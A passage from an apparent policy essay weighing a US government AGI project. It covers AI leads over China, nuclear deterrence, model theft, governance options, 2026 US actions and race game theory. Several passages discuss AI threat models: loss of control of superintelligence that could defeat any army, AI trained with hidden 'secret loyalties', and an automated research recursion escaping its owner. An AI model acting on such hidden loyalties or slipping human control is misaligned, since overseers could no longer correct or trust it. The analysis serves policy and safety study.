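|---|---|---|
| 30 percent a year | 1.07 times | 1.7 times |
| Two doublings a year | 1.4 times | 16 times |

At 30 percent growth, even a two-year lead gives a country the kind of advantage that larger countries have often had over smaller ones without being able to dictate to them. To outproduce its rivals overwhelmingly, a country would need both extraordinary growth and a long lead. Aschenbrenner writes that the leaders' economies would "trounce" the rest within a decade at most, but that assumes the others don't start growing the same way a little later.

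Soldiers also have to learn how to fight with new equipment. In 1940, France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, many of them as good, but Germany had worked out how to use tanks together with radios and aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks. AI could develop such methods, which military planners call doctrine, in simulations, and autonomous drones would need less training than tank crews, so this learning could take much less time. But commanders would still have to trust doctrine that nobody had tested in a real war.

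### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them can lose every conventional battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) therefore treats the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a condition for a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance completely. The Gulf War comparison can support only a claim of subnuclear dominance. That would still matter greatly in a conventional war over Taiwan, for instance, but it would not stop China or Russia from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

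Nuclear powers protect their second-strike forces, the weapons they would use to hit back after an attack, by hiding some in submarines and moving others around on trucks. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists three ways AI might defeat these forces: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or improving missile defenses. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably be decisive even against a nuclear power, and he describes a version of each. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak in to sabotage and "decapitate" the enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

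Opponents of racing take this threat seriously too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI could help a state locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that military planners have long considered a surprise nuclear attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, which could start and end a war within hours. Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could undermine the deterrence that has prevented such an attack.

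The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, although it might put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) summarize the reason in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: defenders could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country might build decoy launchers or send more of its submarines to sea. It would also have its own AI, only slightly worse than the attacker's if the lead is short.

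The defender has the easier task because an attack has to destroy almost everything. Say a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60,

which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, possibly with dozens of warheads. Raising the odds to 99 percent for each submarine still leaves a 10 percent chance of failure. (This treats each attempt as independent. A breakthrough in sensors might expose all ten submarines together, and a hidden flaw in the sensors might spare all ten.) Nor can the attacker rehearse the whole operation. Its leaders would have to stake their cities on an AI system's estimate of something that nobody has ever done.

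Most of these methods also take time, because a country has to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors, probably while the other side watches. A cyberattack on the command network would be faster, so it is the most plausible way to exploit a lead of only months. But it would leave the missiles intact, and a government can arrange in advance for them to launch without an order. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

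A lead of several years in superintelligence might be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and nobody can rule that out for a technology that doesn't exist yet. A lead of a few months probably isn't, unless hacking turns out to be far more powerful than the rest of the evidence suggests. (Fear of such an attack could still be dangerous, whether or not the attack would work.)

### How large the lead is now

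Researchers usually estimate China's distance from the leading American companies from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, while the best American models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released in early November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

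Hacking should be measured separately because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in the summer, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so success there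 doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded military system.

The table applies the lead calculation to these figures and to two others. One is Epoch AI's average for general ability since January 2026, and the other is the estimate in *How far behind are open models?*, which relies on tests whose questions are not public.

| Measurement | Gap | Most it could be worth at ten times the pace |
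|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| General ability, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Hacking, summer 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months | 3.3–5.8 years |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months | 5–5.8 years |
| Private tests, 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 6.7–8.3 years |

None of them comes near the 20 to 30 years of the Gulf War. But gaps between public models can differ from the real lead for several reasons:

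- **Companies keep models back.** Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company holds its best model for four months before release and a Chinese one holds its own for one month, the real gap is three months wider than the public one. An intelligence explosion would give companies more reason to keep their best models to themselves.
- **Public tests flatter some models.** In *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was only four to six months on public benchmarks, about half the gap on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, whether or not they mean to.
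- **Progress is uneven.** AISI saw two closed American models make some of its largest recorded jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and warns that its results don't predict when open models will do the same. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.
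- **Matching a model is not matching its use.** A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many automated researchers. The wide gap in training compute that Luong found between American and Chinese models could therefore matter a great deal once AI does the research.

Most of these reasons suggest that the American lead is longer than the public figures, perhaps close to a year, although China could have stronger closed or secret models, which would make the lead shorter. Even a year is less than the two years that Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead. If the United States uses part of its lead to slow down for safety, that part no longer gives it a military advantage.

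### Theft and copying

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Western labs' better algorithms might, in a few years, give them as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is two to four years of algorithmic progress. But he expected China to steal the algorithms unless the labs improved their security very soon. He wrote that the central ideas could be explained in a one-hour call. Some critics replied that a thief would also need practical know-how that nobody writes down. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese labs had already shown they could train large models. The narrow gaps between Chinese and Western models in 2026 support him on that point, but don't show that anyone stole algorithms.

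Stealing a model's weights would shorten a lead much more than stealing ideas. A country 24 months behind that copies the leader's model and gets it running in a month is then one month behind. If it has as many chips as the leader, it can stay that close by using the stolen model to develop the next one. If it has fewer, it will fall behind again, but from a nearly equal position. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived for this reason. The leader also may not know about the theft and could keep planning around a two-year lead it no longer has.

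A developer can distill a rival's model without espionage, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't get the rival's weights, and its model mostly learns to imitate what the rival's model already does, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. It can still save a follower months of work, particularly on skills that the leader spent a lot of money discovering how to train.

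Distillation works only while outsiders can use the leader's model. If it explains part of today's narrow gap, the gap would widen once American companies stopped releasing their best systems. A secret government project could cut off distillation, but it would still have to keep out spies, and it would lose the sales that help pay for the next generation of chips.

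## Whether a fast timetable requires government control

Suppose AI research does speed up tenfold, and a year's lead is very valuable even if it isn't enough to defeat a nuclear power. The case for a government AGI project still depends on its doing four necessary jobs better than any other arrangement the US government could set up in the same time: protecting the models from theft, deciding who may use them and for what, making developers slow down when a model looks dangerous, and supplying the computing power.

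A government could organize AGI development in at least five ways. A single state project would merge the leading companies, while defense contracting would keep them separate and let the state set terms for what it buys. Under licensing, no company could train or release a powerful model until it met security and safety standards. Under supervision, several companies would keep competing, but officials with full access and the power to order a halt would work inside them. An international project would put one developer under several governments.

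| | Protect the models | Decide who uses them | Slow down for safety | Supply computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single state project** | Best guards, but one prize for every spy | The president, with few outside checks | One decision stops all the work | Can pool the companies' chips |
| **Defense contracting** | Security terms in each contract | The state for what it buys, the companies for the rest | Covers only contracted work | Companies build, the state promises to buy |
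| **Licensing** | One standard for everyone, if inspectors enforce it | The companies, within the law | A regulator can stop everyone at once | Private |
| **Supervised companies** | Several targets, each with state help | Split between companies and state | Inspectors can compare companies and stop any of them | Private |
| **International project** | More countries to vet | Member governments, by vote | Members stop racing one another | Can pool the members' chips |

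These entries assume a competent version of each arrangement. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several in detail and argues that the gap between good and bad versions of each matters more than the number of projects. Its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it describes this as very uncertain. It says with more confidence that nobody should be sure centralizing would do more good than harm.

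### Protecting the models

Theft is the best argument for merging, because a thief has to succeed only once. Say four companies have models worth stealing, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its model in a given year. If the chances are independent, the thief gets at least one model with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

A merged project with the same 10 percent risk would be more than three times as safe. But it would also be a much more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more determined and earlier attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. If that raised its risk to 34 percent, merging would not have made the weights any safer. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and would try harder.

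*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help. The government could give that help to all four companies without merging them.

A government takeover isn't obviously quicker than compulsory standards, which would take time to write. Just Security, a journal of national security law, points out that the president can't lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a statute. A forced merger would presumably need a statute as well, and it would also need money.

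Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible shortcut, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defense contracts. The president might be able to claim enough chips to effectively ban frontier training outside the project without nationalizing any company. She notes that the feasibility of this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If the Act does allow it, the president could probably also use compelled contracts to impose security standards on companies that stay separate. The short timetable therefore favors whichever arrangement the government has prepared in advance, which need not be a state project.

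### Deciding who uses them

Aschenbrenner would put superintelligence under the chain of command that controls nuclear weapons. That is an odd model for someone worried about unaccountable power. Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

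Gibbons sees a similar danger in the AI companies, where one chief executive can release a model that others might use to harm millions. A state project would replace several chief executives with one president. Voters can remove a president, which is an advantage, but they may not get the chance if everything important happens within a year.

Merging would also remove the people best able to notice abuse. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, meaning that someone trains an AI to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Few people outside a single project would have both the skill and a reason to look for this. Suppose three rival companies can each test the model, and each has a 30 percent chance of finding the hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one finds it is

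1 − 0.7³ = 0.66,

and a merger would turn all three rivals into colleagues. The rest of the world would lose access as well, since a monopoly has less reason than competing companies to sell its best systems cheaply.

Supporters of the project can answer that it would have its own checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* contains the most concrete set. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block a training run. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept them anonymous, and the project would have to resolve their complaints. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which intelligence agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In CRITIC's first year, the time a warning took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

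These are good ideas, and a project without them would be reckless. But they are policies, which a project with overwhelming power could ignore. Forethought asks what would stop it and hasn't seen a convincing answer. Competition is a more durable check because companies must compete to survive, whatever officials decide.

Competition may not survive an intelligence explosion either, however, because the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind. Forethought's remedy is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At Aschenbrenner's combined rate for chips and algorithms, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress today, and about two months if algorithms improve ten times as fast:

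12 ÷ (5 + 0.5) = 2.2 months.

The rule limits how much better the leader's AI can be than its competitors', so it would still work when progress sped up. However, more companies would hold models worth stealing, so the rule requires strict security, which is hard to build quickly.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 illustrates why it matters who commands an AI project. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The newsletter Platformer argued that if the company gave in, no law would stop the Pentagon from using Claude for such things. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation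 for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another. Aschenbrenner is right that American courts restrain the executive, but they do not do so reliably. In a merged project, there would have been no separate company that could refuse the Pentagon's terms or sue over its response.

An international project would spread this power among governments. A January 2026 note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty. One precedent is Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites. On a Forethought podcast about the series, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed similarly treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, with voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable.

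A short timetable hurts this arrangement more than the other four. But Intelsat's members started with an interim agreement in 1964 and had a satellite in orbit the next year, although the permanent terms weren't in place until 1973. A small group of allies could also start an AI project under an interim agreement, as long as they didn't need permanent terms before the intelligence explosion ended.

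### Making developers slow down

A single project would end the race that tempts companies to skimp on safety, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought points out that competition also has good effects, since companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build products that customers trust. Regulation could restrain the race without ending competition.

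A single project is safer if the worst danger is one careless company causing an irreversible disaster, because four companies create more chances for that to happen, as they do for theft. But it may be more dangerous if the worst mistake is to rely on a safety method that doesn't work, since everyone would rely on the same method and nobody outside would test it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes avoiding this by giving each approach to safety its own team. That would help with the research, but the teams would still answer to the same leaders, who may want to hear that the model is ready.

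Licensing could provide the main benefit of a merger, because one regulator could tell every company to stop. But most discussion of licensing concerns the release of models to the public, and an intelligence explosion would happen earlier, while a company used an unreleased model for its own research. A company waiting 30 days for permission to release a model could meanwhile use it to build the next one, and at ten times the old pace it would make what used to be 300 days of progress. A license suited to fast progress would have to cover training and internal use. Enforcing it would require officials on site, which would make licensing much the same as supervision.

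The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's testing center, which requires no new law. It fears that whichever administration inherits a compulsory checkpoint will use it as a political weapon. But another Just Security article argues that a voluntary system can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound." If progress is slow, Congress could start with voluntary tests and tighten them after the first company refused. If progress is fast, the first refusal might come when delay is most dangerous, which strengthens the case for compulsory rules. Those rules require the state to have legal powers over developers, but not to own or merge them.

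Those powers would also require expertise that the government has been slow to hire. PYMNTS reported that in June 2026 Saif Khan, a former White House adviser, complained of "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" and an almost "vibes-based" way of approving models. A government without the staff to judge a model isn't ready to build one, unless it takes over the companies' experts.

### Whether the state would add computing power

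In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could bring forward the growth in training compute by about two years. They thought it could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2027. Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that a run of that size would happen in 2030 without such a project.

Money is a weaker reason for a project than it was when they wrote. In its most expensive year the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The same share of an economy of roughly $30 trillion is

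0.004 × $30 trillion = $120 billion.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 investment of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to 740 billion. That is about six times what a program with the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would spend today. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The total includes data centers that serve ordinary customers, so it overstates what goes into training frontier models. Still, a government program of that size would be a minor investor in the industry it was supposed to lead.

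The state could add more by pooling what the companies already have. Suppose four companies hold equal amounts of computing power. Together they have four times as much for a single training run, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is worth

0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 years

of growth. By the rule of thumb that Kwa cites, four times the computing power would also make research about 1.9 times as fast as it is at any one of the companies (4^0.45). This is the best evidence that a state project would add speed, and 1.2 years is more than most estimates of the American lead over China.

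The gain comes only once, and some of it would be lost in the merger. Four companies now try different ideas, and a merged project would probably try fewer. Forethought also expects more bureaucracy. If vetting staff, moving them to a secure site and settling who is in charge halved the pace of research for a year, the country would lose six months of progress. That is tolerable today, but if research were already running ten times as fast, the loss would be five years' worth at today's pace. A merger therefore makes most sense before the explosion, when nobody can be sure that one is coming. Congress might also let the companies share chips for particular training runs without merging.

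Equipment may be harder to find than money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A government can help by speeding up permits and power lines and issuing priority orders, without running the companies.

The case for government control changes if private investors pull back. In late October, fears about the industry's spending helped to wipe $1 trillion from the stock market (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If private money ran out, the largest training runs might depend on state funding. A government that took over for that reason would be rescuing an industry, and progress by then might be much slower than the speed premise requires.

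### The Manhattan Project as a model

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from them. It defends the practice, arguing that a historical case can inform policy even when the technologies differ a lot. For a government AGI project, the differences that matter are in who controls the inputs needed to build each technology.

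In 1942 the government could create a monopoly on the atomic bomb because, as Dubach notes, a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and states could control both. But copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defends the comparison by saying that AI also has a hard part, the enormous cluster needed for training, which the state could monitor as it monitors uranium enrichment. That is a good reply for new models, but it doesn't help once somebody has stolen a finished model, which needs far less hardware to run than to train.

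The Manhattan Project also had a different starting point. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the people, intellectual property and investment in AI are in private hands. The Army built its bomb program almost from nothing, while an AGI project would have to break up and reorganize several large businesses while customers still depended on them. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

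The secrecy that people most often admire in the Manhattan Project also did harm. An essay on Common Dreams recalls that it suppressed the objections of atomic scientists, and that the work continued after the threat of a German bomb, its original justification, had largely passed. If a secret AGI project had a large lead over China, the staff who knew might likewise be unable to say so, and the public would keep paying for a race that the country had already won.

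### Public ownership without a race

Some of the loudest calls for nationalization in 2026 had little to do with an intelligence explosion. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a few untrustworthy "oligarchs" control a weapon of mass destruction, and that other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on taking it from them. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty in a longer version published days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, and argues that the owners should get nothing for their companies, which the government could seize using the Defense Production Act.

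This case doesn't depend on a fast timetable, because a handful of owners could still collect the gains if AI took 20 years to replace office workers. It also doesn't require the state to hurry, keep the work secret or beat China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the related complaint that companies founded to protect the public from commercial pressure gave in to that pressure.

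In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" forms, such as the 50 percent public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants or the shares and profit-sharing that Trump officials have reportedly discussed with AI companies. He argues that an economy finds out which ideas work through competition, and that under government control officials would end up choosing the winners. He thinks broad taxes and general rules could share the wealth or reduce the risks with less damage.

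Thierer's argument is persuasive about money, because the government can tax AI profits without choosing which model to build. It is weaker on catastrophic risk, because a market exposes mistakes by letting some firms make them, and the premise of rapid progress implies that some mistakes would be too large and sudden to learn from. Ackerman fears both the companies' owners and what he calls the Security State, in which he says the companies are embedding themselves. Nationalization would give the Security State what he wants to take from the owners, unless Congress kept the intelligence agencies from controlling the new owner.

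### What Washington has done

By December 2026 the US government had gained a great deal of influence over the AI companies, but it had not started a government-led AGI project. The companies still raised the money, built the models and held the weights.

The government's first steps were mild. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The four biggest cloud spenders invested the combined maximum, $800 million, every eight or nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on speeding up science with AI. Dubach observes that the mission had the language of the Manhattan Project without its structure.

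The US government became much more forceful after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the order's voluntary framework lets the government use the most capable models for up to 30 days before the developer shares them with other partners, and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

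Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a "chaotic" ban on use by foreigners. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone and didn't restore them until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a general release in July.

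In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the result licensing in all but name. The label seems fair for model releases, since the threat behind the system was plain and OpenAI acted as if it needed permission. Conner worries that because the rules are secret, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold up one company's product to help a rival. In October, he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who could see it. Licensing can be public, with deadlines and a right to appeal, but this version had few of the safeguards that make people prefer licensing to state control.

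On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This would bring the country closer to a system of supervised AI companies if the auditors get real access and can report what they find.

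In the latest and furthest-reaching episode, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they might, given enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

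This request was about what the companies may investigate, so it comes closer to running their research than any rule about releasing models does. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the handling of the encryption scare was smart.

The episode is useful evidence about whether the state needs to lead an AGI project. Companies noticed a danger, told the government and got a public warning out without coming under state control. But it is unclear whether every company paused. A legal power to order a pause, with inspectors to confirm it, would fix that. The NSA also has the staff for this problem because it specializes in codes, but that doesn't make it competent to judge whether a model is safe to use for AI research.

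### Aschenbrenner's political forecasts so far

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber "around 26/27 or so" and that officials would ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The mood has changed roughly when he predicted, and for one of the reasons he gave, a frightening demonstration of what AI can do.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of how officials would respond have been less accurate. By May 2026, Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress, no coalition of democracies to build AGI and no use of the Defense Production Act for that purpose. Export controls had loosened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide the next war would be unlikely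 to sell its rival those chips. American companies were also building a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates, which Aschenbrenner had warned against. Dubach wrote before the June order and the restrictions on Anthropic. Those measures fit the forecast better, but they still left AI development to the companies.

He expected the project to be under way "by late 26/27/28," so the deadline hasn't passed. A prediction market on the forecast, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, requires that at least 200 researchers move to a secure location, that the project belong mainly to national security, and that it spend a trillion dollars on computing power. Nothing close to this has happened. In March 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But according to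 Futurism, he added that nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory."

Aschenbrenner told Patel that intelligence agencies would at least have to run the labs' security. That is a much easier test to meet than a trillion dollars and a secret site, but it hasn't been met either. The NSA now examines unreleased models, but VandeHei notes that the labs still handle their own security.

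## Whether the same premises argue against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the first country to build it could overpower every rival, as Aschenbrenner believes, and governments know this. They say that people who believe superintelligence is near and would be decisive should be afraid of racing, but they don't claim that either belief is true.

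### What a race would risk

A nuclear-armed country that expected superintelligence to disable its deterrent would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think such an attack could be limited. China might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories, betting that the United States would not risk its own cities by starting an all-out nuclear war.

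They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then, they say, there is no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it has a good chance of winning, in which case the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't help much, because if Chinese spies can't steal the work to keep up, China has more reason to attack.

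They dismiss the first possibility too quickly. An American official could believe that China will start trying to build AGI in two years and want to finish before then. Luong's account of China, as a country more interested in putting cheap AI into factories than in building AGI, makes this more plausible than it sounds. But a public crash program could well prompt China to start sooner.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control. They argue that if it would give a country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could defeat any army, including its owner's. The risk would also be higher because a country can get that far ahead only if its AI improves faster than rivals can respond, which leaves researchers little time to adapt their safety methods from one model to the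 next.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over China. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee these people or how courts could enforce a ruling against them. A race makes both harder because the project has to be quick and secret.

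Someone who expects a useful but not decisive lead has less to fear from these risks and less reason to hurry. The exception is the risk of war, which depends on what China believes. China could attack a project that it wrongly believed would threaten its deterrent.

### Two games with different answers

People who favor racing often accept that a race is dangerous but think it is unavoidable, because each side would cheat on any agreement to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does.

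A simple model shows what separates the two. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country, and winning the race while keeping control of the result is worth 10. Being dominated is worth 0, as is a disaster, which could be a ruinous war or a loss of control. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, each is half as likely to win as a country racing alone.

With a 10 percent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

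| **Prisoner's dilemma** | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (9 instead of 6) or races too (4.5 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with 4.5, less than the 6 each would have had if both had held back.

If a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a loss of control and an independent 50 percent chance of ending in a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding both is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

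| **Trust dilemma** | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China races, the United States should race too, because its payoff is 2 if it races and 0 if it doesn't. But if China holds back, the United States gets only 4 by racing, less than it would get by also holding back. So neither side has a reason to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep.

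With these values, the game changes when the chance of disaster passes

1 − 6/10 = 40 percent.

The specialists the Harrises interviewed typically put the chance of losing control at 10 to 80 percent, so they would disagree about which game the two countries are playing. For someone who puts it at 10 percent, restraint would be the better choice only if they also thought a ruinous war was at least 33 percent likely.

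Whether a state should race depends as much on the value of winning as on the risk. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above everything else. If so, winning is worth no more to them than mutual restraint, and even a small chance of disaster produces a trust dilemma. But some of the people Katzke and Futerman criticize want more than security. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without a rival. The more a government wants to be without a rival, the more danger it will accept to win.

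How much the two sides must trust each other also depends on the numbers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), so p > 1/9.

Each country would need to be only 11 percent sure that the other would show restraint. With the payoffs in the second table above, it would need to be 50 percent sure, and if the chance of disaster fell to 45 percent, it would need to be 85 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. A mild preference does leave the type of game unchanged, but restraint would then require very good verification.

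Fear alone can also start a race. In one example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, even though it would prefer that nobody did. It would hold back only if it could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

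Both tables treat a country as a single person, but rulers and citizens may value the outcomes differently. Suppose citizens value victory at only 5, because the people who control the winning system may no longer need their votes. Citizens would then prefer mutual restraint even if racing were perfectly safe. A ruler who expects victory to bring power for life might value it at 20. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to that ruler, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a harm to the country may attract the person who makes the decision. Katzke and Futerman could reply that rulers die in wars too, but people with more to win tend to accept worse odds. This objection applies most strongly to a country where nobody can remove the ruler, but a secret project would also make it harder to remove a leader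 in a democracy.

### Deterring a race with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fast progress for much the same reasons as Aschenbrenner. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. Even if the copies made progress only ten times as fast as humans do, they point out, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and progress might be much faster. They call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" and accept that it could give one country control over all the others. But they also think that a country running one at full speed would probably lose control of it.

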